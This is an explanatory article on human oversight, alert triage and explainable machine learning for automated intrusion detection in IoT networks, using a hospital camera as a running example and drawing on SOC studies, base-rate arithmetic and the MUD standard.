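# Human Oversight and Explainable AI as Safeguards for Automated Security Decisions in the Internet of Things

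## Automated defence of connected devices and the people who supervise it

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical devices with network connections, such as cameras, thermostats, infusion pumps and factory sensors. *Foundational Cybersecurity Activities for IoT Product Manufacturers* (Fagan, Megas and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines an IoT device as one that has a sensor or actuator that interacts directly with the physical world and an interface to a network. The field overlaps with operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical processes in factories, power grids and water plants.

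Attackers take over such devices in large numbers. In November 2026 Google and its partners dismantled a botnet (a network of hijacked machines under one controller) of more than 1.3 million television boxes. Krebs on Security (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, reports that hidden software on the boxes rented out their owners' internet connections to strangers. *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (Pogorelec, 2026) identifies the two types as routers and cameras, based on figures from the security vendor Zscaler. Zscaler was also still blocking traffic aimed at a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys equipment.

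Connected devices are too numerous for people to monitor by hand, so organisations use an intrusion detection system (IDS), software that examines network traffic or device behaviour and raises an alert when it detects signs of an attack. Many of these systems now rely on machine learning, and some respond automatically, for example by blocking traffic or isolating a device, without waiting for a person. The models make mistakes, and two safeguards are available: a person who supervises the decisions, and an explanation of why the model made them.

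### From a camera's traffic to a response

Suppose a camera in a hospital corridor has sent video to the same recorder for months, then one night starts contacting addresses it has never used before. The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack Dahua IP Cameras in Ukraine Using P2P Access* (2026) covers real attacks on cameras. Ukraine's computer emergency response team warned that attackers had broken into them by combining predictable serial numbers with weak passwords or firmware flaws.

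Detection usually happens at the gateway, the box that connects the cameras to the rest of the network. NIST's *Considerations for Managing IoT Cybersecurity and Privacy Risks* gives two reasons. Owners cannot add security software to many IoT devices, and one gateway protecting many devices takes less upkeep than separate protection inside each. The gateway may first need to identify a device as a camera. *zCamInspector*, the system in *Flow-Based Detection and Identification of Zero-Day IoT Cameras* (2025), does this using 62 numerical summaries of traffic, without relying on particular addresses or ports.

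Those summaries are the model's features, and they are the only information it has about the camera. *Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) describes an early detector that computes 115 statistics each time a packet arrives. They come from 23 measures of packet size, packet count and the delay between packets, each taken over five time windows that reach from 100 milliseconds to one minute into the past. The windows supply context, because a single request to open a connection looks the same whether it is routine or one of millions in a flood meant to knock a server offline.

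Kitsune then turns the features into an anomaly score using autoencoders, small neural networks that learn to reproduce their input after compressing it through a narrow middle layer. An autoencoder trained only on normal traffic reproduces similar traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly. The anomaly score measures this reproduction error. For n features with true values x and reproduced values y, it is √(Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² / n). Kitsune splits the 115 statistics among many small autoencoders, and a final autoencoder combines their errors.

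Kitsune raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold. The threshold is the highest score recorded on normal traffic during training, multiplied by a sensitivity setting of 1 or more that the operator chooses. Mirsky and colleagues tested the detector on a working network of surveillance cameras and ran it on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, so the method suits the hardware a gateway is likely to have.

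In the hospital, the camera's new connections would change the packet counts and delays, which would push the reconstruction error past the threshold and trigger an alert. Depending on its policy, the system might then only log the event, block the unknown addresses, or quarantine the camera by cutting it off from all or most of the network.

A high score means only that the traffic is unusual, and a firmware update from a new server could also produce one. A detector can also miss malware, because it learns whatever the device did during training as normal. The television boxes in the botnet left the factory with the malware already installed, so a detector trained on such a box's first week would learn the malware's traffic as normal.

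### Why a camera is harder to defend than a laptop

On an office computer, an administrator can log in, read the event records, see which program opened the connection and install a patch. NIST describes many IoT devices as "black boxes" that offer little or none of this. Some have no screen or other user interface, and some keep no security log or keep one that the owner cannot read. They may also provide no information about which outside services they depend on, so the person who gets the alert about the hospital camera may have no list to check whether the unknown address belongs to the manufacturer.

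The hardware is weak as well. *An Explainable XGBoost-Based Framework for IoT Attack Detection* lists severe limits, including those on computation, memory, energy and patching. Fagan and colleagues add strict cost limits and service lives that often last decades, while NIST warns that a manufacturer may end support long before the buyer stops using the product. Each manufacturer has its own software, and the manufacturer or a cloud company may partly control the device. Even the gateway cannot monitor everything, because some devices talk to each other directly by radio and some use protocols that ordinary security tools cannot read.

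Mistakes in automated defence can have physical consequences when the devices control physical systems. Confidentiality often gets the most attention in office systems, but NIST ranks availability and integrity higher for many IoT devices, because a device that stops or misbehaves can damage equipment or endanger people. Isolating a laptop by mistake disrupts someone's work, while isolating a device that controls a door, a pump or a ventilation system may cause the harm the defence was meant to prevent. Even automatic patching, standard practice in offices, can take a critical service down, and NIST accepts that an organisation might reasonably hold a patch back until staff are on site.

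In a large organisation, alerts may go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews them and responds to attacks. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) put the typical team at two to ten people. The team first triages each alert, deciding whether to close it as harmless or investigate further. A household with a doorbell camera has no such team, and Fagan and colleagues note that home users also generally lack formal security frameworks.

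### Four outcomes, two ratios

A detector's verdict on an event has four possible outcomes. A true positive is an attack that raises an alert, and a false positive is a harmless event that raises one. A true negative is a harmless event that raises no alert, and a false negative is an attack that raises none. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and precision is the share of alerts that are attacks.

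In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) trained several models on recorded IoT traffic. The strongest overall was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. It caught 97.2% of attacks and raised false alarms on 0.46% of harmless traffic. The table applies these rates to an invented network with 100,000 events, of which 100 are attacks.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Attack (100 events) | 97 true positives | 3 false negatives |
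| Harmless (99,900 events) | 460 false positives | 99,440 true negatives |

Recall is 97%. Precision is 97 out of 557, or about 17%, so roughly five alerts in six are false. On Tolay's balanced test, where half of the events were attacks, the same model had a precision of 99.5%. The difference comes from the base rate, the share of examined events that are attacks. Tolay's main test set is about 95% attacks, a mix no working hospital network will resemble, so high precision on that set is a poor guide to how many alerts a reviewer should believe.

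Overall accuracy can also hide poor detection of rarer attacks. *CICIoT2023*, which introduced the dataset that Tolay used, describes 33 kinds of attack on a laboratory network of 105 devices, many of them cameras. One of its models sorted traffic into eight classes with 99.4% accuracy but labelled 1,140 of 5,433 records of web-based attacks as benign. Floods of junk traffic, which are easy to recognise, make up most of the data and so largely determine the overall accuracy.

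Moving the alert threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. When Tolay lowered the threshold of a simpler model, logistic regression, from 0.50 to 0.11, recall on the main test rose from 0.83 to 0.92, but the share of harmless traffic that raised an alarm rose from 31% to 69%. No threshold removes both kinds of error, so people look for something outside the model to handle the rest.

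The four categories are also harder to separate in practice. A hospital's own scheduled vulnerability scan behaves like an attacker's scan, so a detector that flags it has recognised the pattern correctly. Moosmann and colleagues note that researchers disagree on whether such "benign triggers" count as false positives. Anyone reporting how often people correct a detector must first decide whether to count them that way.

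### What the person and the explanation are for

Human supervision comes in two main forms. Under approval before action, often called "human in the loop", the system waits for a person's consent. Under supervision with a veto, or "human on the loop", the system acts while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. The explanation is usually a feature attribution, which rates how much each input contributed to the model's decision. SHAP and LIME are the two most common methods. For the hospital camera, the attribution might show that the packet rate and the number of new connections raised the model's score.

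People expect at least four different things of these safeguards, and succeeding at one does not mean succeeding at the others. The most obvious is catching errors, as when a reviewer sees that a quarantined camera was only fetching an update and releases it. The reviewer needs evidence beyond the model's score to do this. The explanation does not supply that evidence, because it only describes what the model used. At best, it can show the reviewer where to look.

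Human oversight also serves to assign responsibility. Moosmann and colleagues note that analysts have to justify their decisions to customers, especially the wrong ones. They gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six cases built from that centre's real alarms and asked for a verdict and a reason. The verdict was correct in 83% of the answers, but only 39% of the explanations named the actual cause. The study covers one small team and general network alarms, mostly from office systems, but it shows that an organisation can have a named person behind each decision, and get most decisions right, without having anyone who can reliably explain why they were right.

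Human supervision can also improve the model. Mirsky and colleagues observe that detectors trained on labelled examples need an expert to label traffic and update the model from time to time, because attacks change and normal traffic differs between networks. A reviewer's verdicts could serve as those labels. But if the reviewer merely approves the model's output, the labels repeat the model's errors and the next version is trained on them.

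The last purpose of explanations is to earn trust, but more trust is not always better. A persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict would lead an analyst to trust that verdict. Tolay also cautions that attributions alone do not establish an analyst's trust, or even show that the model relied on sensible features.

### Automation bias, correction and rubber-stamping

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking the evidence oneself. In *Automation*, a late-1990s report to the US space agency NASA, Skitka distinguishes two resulting errors. A commission error happens when a person follows the aid's wrong advice without verifying it, or despite evidence against it. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In the hospital, quarantining a healthy camera because of a false alert would be a commission error, and overlooking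 a hijacked one because no alert appeared would be an omission error.

Skitka tested 80 undergraduates on a simulated flight task. They tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events. Half the participants had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. They knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events, and the aided group missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for the group without an aid. On six other events, the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, and participants followed it an average of 3.92 times.

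The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, because the aid was right most of the time. A detector can therefore improve the total result while making its supervisors perform worse when they are needed. Participants who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Students at a simulator differ greatly from hospital security staff, and the experiment did not involve networks, but the right answer to every event was known and in plain view, which is rarely the case with workplace records.

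That design also suggests how to distinguish correction from rubber-stamping. An override is any decision that departs from the automated verdict, rightly or wrongly. It is a correction only if the verdict was wrong and the person's decision was right. Rubber-stamping means approving a verdict without a check that could have changed the outcome. The time a reviewer takes does not show whether they made such a check. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on the camera's score and attribution but cannot find out who owns the unknown address has not made one. Another reviewer who knows that an update was due that night may correct the verdict in seconds.

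How often a reviewer agrees with a detector is weak evidence of whether they check its verdicts carefully. If the detector is right 97 times in 100, a careful reviewer will agree with it about 97 times, and a careless one who approves everything will agree 100 times. The override rate is easy to log, but it cannot separate the two. A fair test uses cases in which the truth is known and counts both the wrong verdicts the reviewer reversed and the right verdicts they left alone. Both counts are needed because someone who rejects every alert scores perfectly on the first while letting every detected attack through.

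Even a reviewer who passed that test would cover only the events in the table that raised an alert. Careful triage could in principle clear all 460 false alerts among the 557, but the three missed attacks are among the 99,443 events that raised no alert. A reviewer has no chance to consent to or veto a response to those attacks unless somebody searches for them.

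## How little time and attention each alert can get

The speed of attacks and the volume of alerts both limit what a reviewer can check. A flood of junk traffic that lasts 40 seconds is over before anyone opens the alert, even on a quiet shift. An intrusion that takes all night leaves plenty of time for review, but the alert about it may be one of 25,000 that day. Hiring more reviewers helps with the volume of alerts but not with the speed of attacks.

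### Floods that end within minutes

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines send traffic at once to knock a server or network offline. Hijacked cameras and routers supply much of this traffic. Cloudflare (2026), whose network sits in front of more than 20% of the web, blocked 18.2 million floods aimed at network connections in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 0.44 seconds. Of these, 96% ended in under ten minutes. For the first half of the year, Cloudflare (2026) reported that 90.6% ended that quickly and described record-breaking attacks that lasted 35 seconds.

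Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025) describes a network of about 500,000 hijacked devices, including cameras, video recorders and home routers. Its floods reached full strength almost instantly and held their peak for only 30 to 70 seconds. They also varied the packets at random, which made simple filtering rules useless. The largest reached 29.7 terabits per second in October 2025. Law enforcement dismantled Aisuru and three other large IoT botnets in early 2026. The number of floods above one terabit per second fell from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third, but the number of smaller floods kept growing.

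Cloudflare concludes that there is "no practical window for human intervention". It has an interest in saying so because it sells automated mitigation, but the claim is hard to dispute for a 35-second flood. It is weaker for a nine-minute flood, which an analyst already at the screen might still shorten. Around 700,000 of the quarter's floods lasted ten minutes or more, and the longest from Mirai, a family of IoT malware, lasted 49.7 hours. Cloudflare's figures also cover only floods that its own systems blocked, and attackers may give up on a blocked target sooner than on an undefended one.

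People still have work to do after a short flood ends. Cloudflare notes that after-effects such as unstable routing and failing applications can take hours or days to clear.

The owner of a camera used in the flood has more time to respond than the flood's target. In September 2025, 74% of the internet addresses attacking for Aisuru were active for two days or less. By 9 October, nearly 87% of the traffic came from addresses that had attacked before. Addresses identify devices only roughly, because home connections change theirs, but the later figure suggests that many devices stayed infected from one flood to the next. If the hospital's corridor camera had been among them, nobody could have stopped its 40 seconds of flooding by hand, but a technician could have found and cleaned it before the next attack.

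### Intrusions that leave minutes or hours

Breaking into a network usually takes longer than flooding it, because the attacker has to explore the network, find passwords and move between machines. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reconstructs a November 2021 break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research centre at the University of Illinois. At 03:42 the attacker connected to a database server through an account that had no password. Two minutes later they downloaded three files and began using the server to scan outside machines, which set off the first alert. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 07:11.

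During those three hours and 27 minutes, the server set off 1,100 alerts and tried to guess passwords over 5,164 connections. Machines normally averaged 0.14 alerts each in a four-hour window, so the evidence was easy to see. Automation did better on a simpler part of the attack. When the attacker scanned at least 35 internal machines from outside, the centre's router blocked the scan automatically.

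The time of day probably affected how much attention an alert got, because NCSA's SOC runs day and night but has more people working during the day. Among the centre's past attacks with usable timestamps, more began outside working hours than within them, but discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning. Attacks were discovered most often on Mondays and least often on Sundays.

Attackers who use AI tools can now do a lot in three and a half hours. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) describes Microsoft's investigation of an intrusion at an internet service provider, in which the attackers used CyberStrikeAI, an AI platform built for authorised security testing. *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives the timings from Microsoft's account. The attackers were querying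 subscriber records about seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered. Within 13 minutes, they placed web shells, scripts that accept commands through a web page, on three neighbouring servers. When the servers could not connect directly to the outside, the attackers built an internal relay within minutes.

Microsoft could not tell how the operator and the AI had divided the work, so the timings do not measure what the AI did alone. But they show that a response like NCSA's would have saved little, because at that pace the attackers would have had the customer data and three more servers before 4 a.m., when the analyst was still three hours away.

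Google has described similar attacks. Its *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offers guidance against "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using ARTEX, another AI framework for security testing. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) summarises the findings of Google's later *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November. On an exposed server, Google found a system that compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, works out which flaw the patch fixed, and writes and launches an attack on it, all without a person. The system targeted websites, but the method suits any product whose owners are slow to patch, including many connected devices.

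Some attacks that use AI still leave people time to respond. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* covers a campaign in which attackers used AI agents to break into a cloud system and then plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. An alert in the first hour would have left an attentive team time to act. Google also observes that the current tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. Investigators chose to publish these cases, which all involved servers, websites or cloud systems, so they show what is possible but are weak evidence about the average attack on a camera or a pump.

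### Why most alerts are false even when the detector is good

For the slower attacks, the reviewer's main problem is the number of other alerts. Suppose a detector examines 1,000,000 traffic records a day, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 99% of the malicious records and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real follows from Bayes' rule. With base rate p, detection rate d and false-positive rate f:

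share of alerts that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is 0.0001, d is 0.99 and f is 0.001, which gives 0.09, so only 9% of alerts are real. The detector raises 99 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a day. If an analyst spends five minutes on each, these roughly 1,100 alerts take about 92 hours. A team of ten, the top of the typical range Moosmann and colleagues gave, has 80 working hours in a day.

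Lowering the false-positive rate changes the picture quickly:

| False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% | 92 |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% | 17 |
| 0.001% | 99 | 10 | 91% | 9 |

Cutting false alarms tenfold reduces the work from more than eleven eight-hour shifts to about two. Another tenfold cut saves only about eight hours more, because the 99 true alerts still take just over eight hours. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% instead adds one true alert and leaves the share of alerts that are real at 9%. Stefan Axelsson brought this argument to intrusion detection in 1999 and concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system more than the ability to recognise attacks does.

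A false-alert rate that looks excellent in a laboratory can produce more alerts than people can review at this scale. Tolay's strongest model wrongly flagged 0.46% of harmless traffic. At a million records a day, that rate would produce about 4,600 false alerts, which would take 383 hours to review. A single camera can generate that many records if the detector scores every packet, as Mirsky and colleagues' Kitsune does. A camera that sends only a dozen packets a second sends more than a million a day.

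When a network has fewer attacks, a smaller share of its alerts are real. If only 10 of the million records are malicious and nothing else changes, about 1% of alerts are real. Analysts at an organisation that keeps most attackers out therefore have even more tedious alerts to read.

The calculation treats every alert as a separate five-minute job, which overstates the work. The 100 malicious records might all belong to one attack, and an analyst who recognises it can handle them together. Detection tools merge related alerts for this reason, but merging loses information. NCSA's monitoring tool combined all the scans from one attacking address into a single alert and left out the list of machines scanned. Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52% of alerts until they went back to the raw connection logs. An analyst reading a merged alert about a hospital network might not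 know whether the attacker had scanned the cameras or the infusion pumps.

### What operations centres have measured

Yang and colleagues' 2024 USENIX Security study also counted alerts, covering 115.6 million network alerts at NCSA between 2018 and 2022. Until August 2020 the centre received about 134,000 a day, partly because of a surge in early 2018, when a new variant of Mirai was scanning the internet for machines to infect. From December 2020 the average was about 25,000 a day, and a router now handled 44.9% of them automatically by blocking the addresses involved. That left 13,764 alerts a day for a team of nine.

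If all nine analysts had done nothing but triage for eight hours every day, they would have had about 19 seconds for each alert. At five minutes per alert, triage would have taken more than 1,100 hours a day. In practice, analysts close groups of familiar alerts at once and pick out the unusual ones, so most alerts get no individual attention.

Between December 2020 and July 2022, only 1,114 of the 14.4 million alerts, or roughly one in 13,000, were related to a successful attack. Even that rate is inflated by the database intrusion of November 2021, which produced 1,101 of them. Two other attacks produced the remaining 13. In one of these, someone secretly mined cryptocurrency on an internal account, which set off a single alert on a day with 24,921 alerts.

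The network alerts also failed to reveal four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Account owners noticed two of those, and other people or tools found the other two. NCSA is a single centre with an unusually open network, and its alerts mostly concern servers, so its numbers will not apply to a hospital or factory. However, its base rate was far below the one in the worked example, so rates that low can occur in practice.

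Survey figures also suggest that teams have little time for each alert, though they are less precise. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, a paper for the security training organisation SANS, reports that enterprises face more than 3,000 alerts a day. A ten-person team could give each of those about a minute and a half. Fuchs cites the SANS 2025 SOC Survey finding that two-thirds of teams cannot keep pace, and adds that many organisations leave nearly half of all alerts uninvestigated. Surveys rely on teams to judge their own workload, and one organisation may count as a single alert what another counts as fifty, so the 3,000 and NCSA's 13,764 are not really comparable.

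When nobody investigates an alert, an attack continues if the system is waiting for approval to act. If the system acts first and relies on a person to reverse its mistakes, a healthy device stays cut off until somebody complains.

An alert can also reach a person who does not act on it. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, retell the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target. A newly bought detection tool spotted the malware, and the company's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where the team took no action. The tool could have deleted the file automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say switching it off is common because most teams have learned from false alarms to distrust any automatic action that might disrupt the business.

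### Whether a correct match can be a false positive

*99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi and colleagues, reports what analysts thought, based on a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 people in seven SOCs. The study did not count alerts, so the 99% in its title is not a measured rate. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. By contrast, SOC staff in an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues did not regard false positives as a significant problem, although they did complain about the volume of alerts.

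Much of the contradiction comes from how analysts use the term "false positive". Those whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed distinguished false alarms, where no security event happened, from benign triggers, where the alert correctly matched an event with a legitimate cause. They attributed most of their so-called false positives to benign triggers. An analyst who counts only false alarms can therefore truthfully say that false positives are rare, while a colleague who counts every wasted investigation can say that nearly all alerts are false positives.

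The precision of the alerts depends heavily on what counts as a true positive. Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million NCSA alerts by cause. Successful attacks accounted for 0.01%, failed attempts for 27% and benign triggers for 49%, and the researchers could not explain the remaining 24%. If only successful attacks count as true positives, precision is 0.01%. Adding failed attempts raises it to 27%, and adding benign triggers, on the ground that the rule matched correctly, raises it to 76%.

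Each definition is reasonable. A vendor can fairly say that a tool built to detect scanning should get credit for detecting a scan. Some researchers call alerts about failed attacks "irrelevant positives" because no damage followed, but Alahmadi and colleagues object that somebody malicious still caused them. A benign trigger takes an analyst as much time to triage as a false alarm, so a measure of workload should count both. A measure of the detector's quality should count them separately, because they need different fixes. Better rules or a better model can remove false alarms, but not alerts about a hospital's own vulnerability scan, because nothing in the traffic shows that the IT department scheduled the scan.

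That fact is often hard to find. At NCSA, some benign triggers came from outside security firms, whose tests of the centre's defences set off 2.7 million alerts. Others came from scanners that departments had set up without properly telling the SOC. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, turned out to be a scanner that a SOC member had installed to test the blocking system and never documented.

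The dispute also affects how engineers train detectors. Yang and colleagues warn that if engineers label benign triggers as malicious, the model may learn the pattern and produce even more irrelevant alerts. Labelling them as benign is no better, because the same traffic from a stranger would be an attack. Public datasets mostly avoid the problem by labelling everything as either attack or benign.

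Anomaly detectors like those often used to protect connected devices make the distinction even harder to draw. A benign trigger requires a rule that the traffic correctly matched, but Kitsune has no rule about scans or malware and only measures how unusual the traffic is. When the hospital camera fetches firmware from a new server, the alert is correct in the sense that the traffic is unusual, but by that standard almost any harmless alert is a benign trigger. It makes more sense to ask what the reviewer needed to know to close the alert, and whether anyone could have supplied that information in advance.

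### Giving the first look to a language model

Since people cannot read every alert, some teams are trying large language models to read them first. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of organising such a model on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack on an office-type network. The model could search the surrounding logs before it closed an alert or passed it to an analyst. The five methods missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. Asking the model to review its own decisions made the results worse. In one method, the review corrected 16 errors but turned 79 right answers into wrong ones.

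The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges between them. The system required stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to an analyst. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in the test, so most of the alerts sent to analysts were real attacks. The published scores imply that the system passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts.

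At the same rate, NCSA's 13,764 daily alerts would fall to around 160, or about 13 hours of work, which a team of nine could manage. The real figure would probably be higher, because nearly all the harmless alerts in the test were successful logins, routine encrypted connections or generic notices, which are easier to dismiss than an undocumented scanner.

Four of the original five methods dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts when their searches returned no records, although an empty result shows only that one search found nothing. This weakness matters particularly for IoT devices because many keep no security log. A search for the hospital camera's activity could easily return nothing while an attacker was using the camera.

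## Which actions wait for a person and which do not

A security team that cannot review every alert has to decide in advance which responses the system may carry out alone. The decision can depend on both the action and the device. A gateway can log a camera's unusual connection without anyone's permission, but somebody may need to check whether a patient is attached to an infusion pump before the gateway cuts the pump off from the network.

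*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels of AI autonomy for SOC work, from manual to fully autonomous, and matches them to roles for the analyst. The levels measure how much the AI does, but the timing of human judgement also matters because it determines which mistakes a person can still prevent. People can set rules before any alert exists, approve each action, veto an action during a short delay, or review it afterwards and reverse it.

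### Four points at which a person can decide

A person who sets rules beforehand has no alert to look at, but can take days to work from a list of devices, the manufacturers' instructions and their own knowledge of what each device is for. They can rule out a whole class of mistakes at once, for instance by forbidding the system to isolate any infusion pump automatically. Rules are also the only form of human judgement that works against a 40-second flood, because a person has made the decisions before the flood starts. Rules fail when the person who set them did not foresee the situation, or when the network changes and nobody updates them.

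When a person must approve an action before the system takes it, the reviewer sees the alert, the model's score, the proposed response and perhaps an explanation. The reviewer has only as long as the attack needs to do its damage, minus the time the alert has already spent in the queue. A careful reviewer can stop a mistaken block before it disrupts anything, but every real attack continues during the review.

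Approval also adds the reviewer's mistakes to the detector's, because anyone who can dismiss false alerts can also dismiss true ones. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a detector that catches 98.4% of attacks and an analyst who recognises 90% of those. When the analyst has time to review only 12% of the alerts, 97.1% of attacks still lead to a response, and the false-alarm rate is 12.6%. When the analyst reviews every alert, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.7%, but only 88.5% of attacks lead to a response. That last figure is 98.4% multiplied by 90%, so it depends on the assumed skill of the analyst.

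With a veto during a delay, the system acts unless a person stops it. For example, it announces that it will quarantine the camera in five minutes. The reviewer has the same information as under approval but must decide before the countdown ends. In the 2021 break-in at NCSA, a five-minute countdown from the first alert would have isolated the database server before 03:50, over three hours before an analyst did so by hand. It would also have isolated every machine behind a false alert that night. If nobody is watching, a veto is full automation with a five-minute delay, and a single analyst adds little oversight when thirty countdowns run at once.

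The person who reviews an action afterwards has the most information, including what the device did next and whether anyone complained. The attack no longer limits how long the reviewer can take, though a wrong block does more harm the longer it lasts. The reviewer can shorten a mistake but cannot prevent it. The hospital can reconnect a camera in seconds, but it may never recover the video the camera failed to send while it was blocked.

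Reviewing afterwards works badly when the automated action was to do nothing. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model decided which alerts analysts should see. It closed about 90% of the false alerts, cutting them from 32.7 a day to around three. It also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence showed an attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had caught did not appear in the analysts' queue. Nobody complains about a wrongly closed alert, as somebody eventually would about a wrongly isolated camera, so a team has to sample closed alerts to find such errors.

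### Letting the manufacturer describe normal traffic

Most owners cannot write good rules for their devices because they do not know what each device needs to contact. Lear, Droms and Romascanu (2019) give that job to the manufacturer in *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification*, an internet standard also known as RFC 8520. They reason that a laptop may need to contact almost anything, whereas a light bulb has one purpose. If the bulb needs only the service that lets its owner control it by phone, the network can block all its other connections.

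A Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD) works as follows:

1. When the device joins the network, it transmits a web address. It can do so in its request for a network address, in a security certificate or in an announcement to the neighbouring switch.
2. A program on the owner's network, the MUD manager, downloads a file from that address and checks the manufacturer's digital signature.
3. The manager turns the file into access rules for the router or switch.

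The file can name particular cloud services or broader classes, such as devices from the same manufacturer or anything on the local network. A printer's file might let anyone send documents to the printer, restrict its settings page to the local network and deny all other traffic. Devices can still look up domain names and check the time unless the file forbids it.

For the hospital camera, the file might list the video recorder and the manufacturer's update server. A firmware update from that server would then be expected traffic, and a connection to an unlisted address would fail without a model having to score it. An analyst who is stuck on whether an unfamiliar address belongs to the manufacturer could also check the file.

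Lear and colleagues describe the MUD file's contents as "not directives, but suggestions", so the local administrator still decides whether to follow them. They also advise the MUD manager to ask for an administrator's approval whenever a file changes, partly because someone who acquires a manufacturer's lapsed domain name could publish a new file that looks valid. In a hospital with hundreds of device models, these requests would arrive steadily. An administrator who cannot tell a legitimate new cloud service from a malicious one will probably approve them all.

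MUD suits devices that communicate with few others, and Lear and colleagues exclude general-purpose computers and devices that communicate widely. It mainly protects the device itself, and offers the rest of the network less protection if that device is compromised. For example, MUD does not block an attacker who controls the camera through a permitted service. A device without a certificate can also claim to be a different product, so the standard calls for extra checks before the network grants it more access. MUD also relies on an honest manufacturer. The television boxes that shipped with malware could have come with a file that permitted the malware's traffic.

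*eBPF-Based Real-Time DDoS Mitigation for IoT Edge Devices* (Tolay, 2025) adds that MUD depends on manufacturers adopting it and describing their products accurately. A hospital will therefore have some devices without a usable MUD file and others whose files permit traffic an attacker can exploit. For these devices, it needs a way to respond to suspicious behavior as well as to broken rules.

### Responses between ignoring and isolating

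A suspicious device does not have to be either left alone or cut off. The table shows four responses for the hospital camera.

| Response | Effect on the camera | Cost if the alert was false |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | Traffic continues, and the gateway records more of it | Storage and reading time |
| Rate limit | The camera can send only so many packets a second | Delayed or degraded video |
| Block one destination | Video still reaches the recorder, but the unknown address is out of reach | Perhaps a missed firmware update |
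| Quarantine | The camera loses all or most of the network | No picture until someone restores it |

The milder responses do less harm when the detector is wrong, but they also give less protection against a real attack. A rate limit weakens a flood, which needs many packets, but barely hinders password theft, which needs very few. Blocking one address works until the attacker switches to another.

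*A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation* (Tolay, 2026) proposes a gateway that chooses among such responses. The design uses two features of Linux, an operating system that many gateways run. eBPF lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, after an automatic safety check. XDP runs such a program on each packet as it arrives, before most of the kernel's own processing, so the gateway can discard a flood of packets with little computation.

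The program in the kernel only looks up the current rules in a shared table and passes, drops or redirects each packet. Outside the kernel, slower software summarises the traffic, and a model calculates a risk score for a device or a connection. A policy controller combines this score with the device's role and importance, its recent alerts and any local exceptions. It then picks a response from an approved list and writes it into the table, where it applies to later packets. The first malicious packets normally get through, because the model scores summaries of traffic that has already passed.

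The model in this design never blocks anything by itself. The same high score might lead to a temporary block for a corridor camera and to a message to an administrator for an infusion pump, because the policy requires more confidence, a narrower action or a person's confirmation for critical devices. If the evidence is ambiguous, the controller should only monitor the device or apply a narrow limit. The controller usually has to request quarantine from a firewall or switch.

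Every disruptive action has an expiry time, and an administrator can end it earlier. The expiry prevents a forgotten mistake from keeping a healthy camera offline all weekend, for example. But a hijacked camera also comes back online when the action expires, unless someone has looked at it by then or the detector flags it again.

The system explains an action after taking it, so that generating the explanation does not delay an urgent response. In Tolay's example, an administrator reads that the gateway slowed a camera's traffic because the camera's outgoing connection attempts had risen sharply and it was contacting an unusually large number of destinations. The administrator can then confirm, narrow, extend or reverse the limit.

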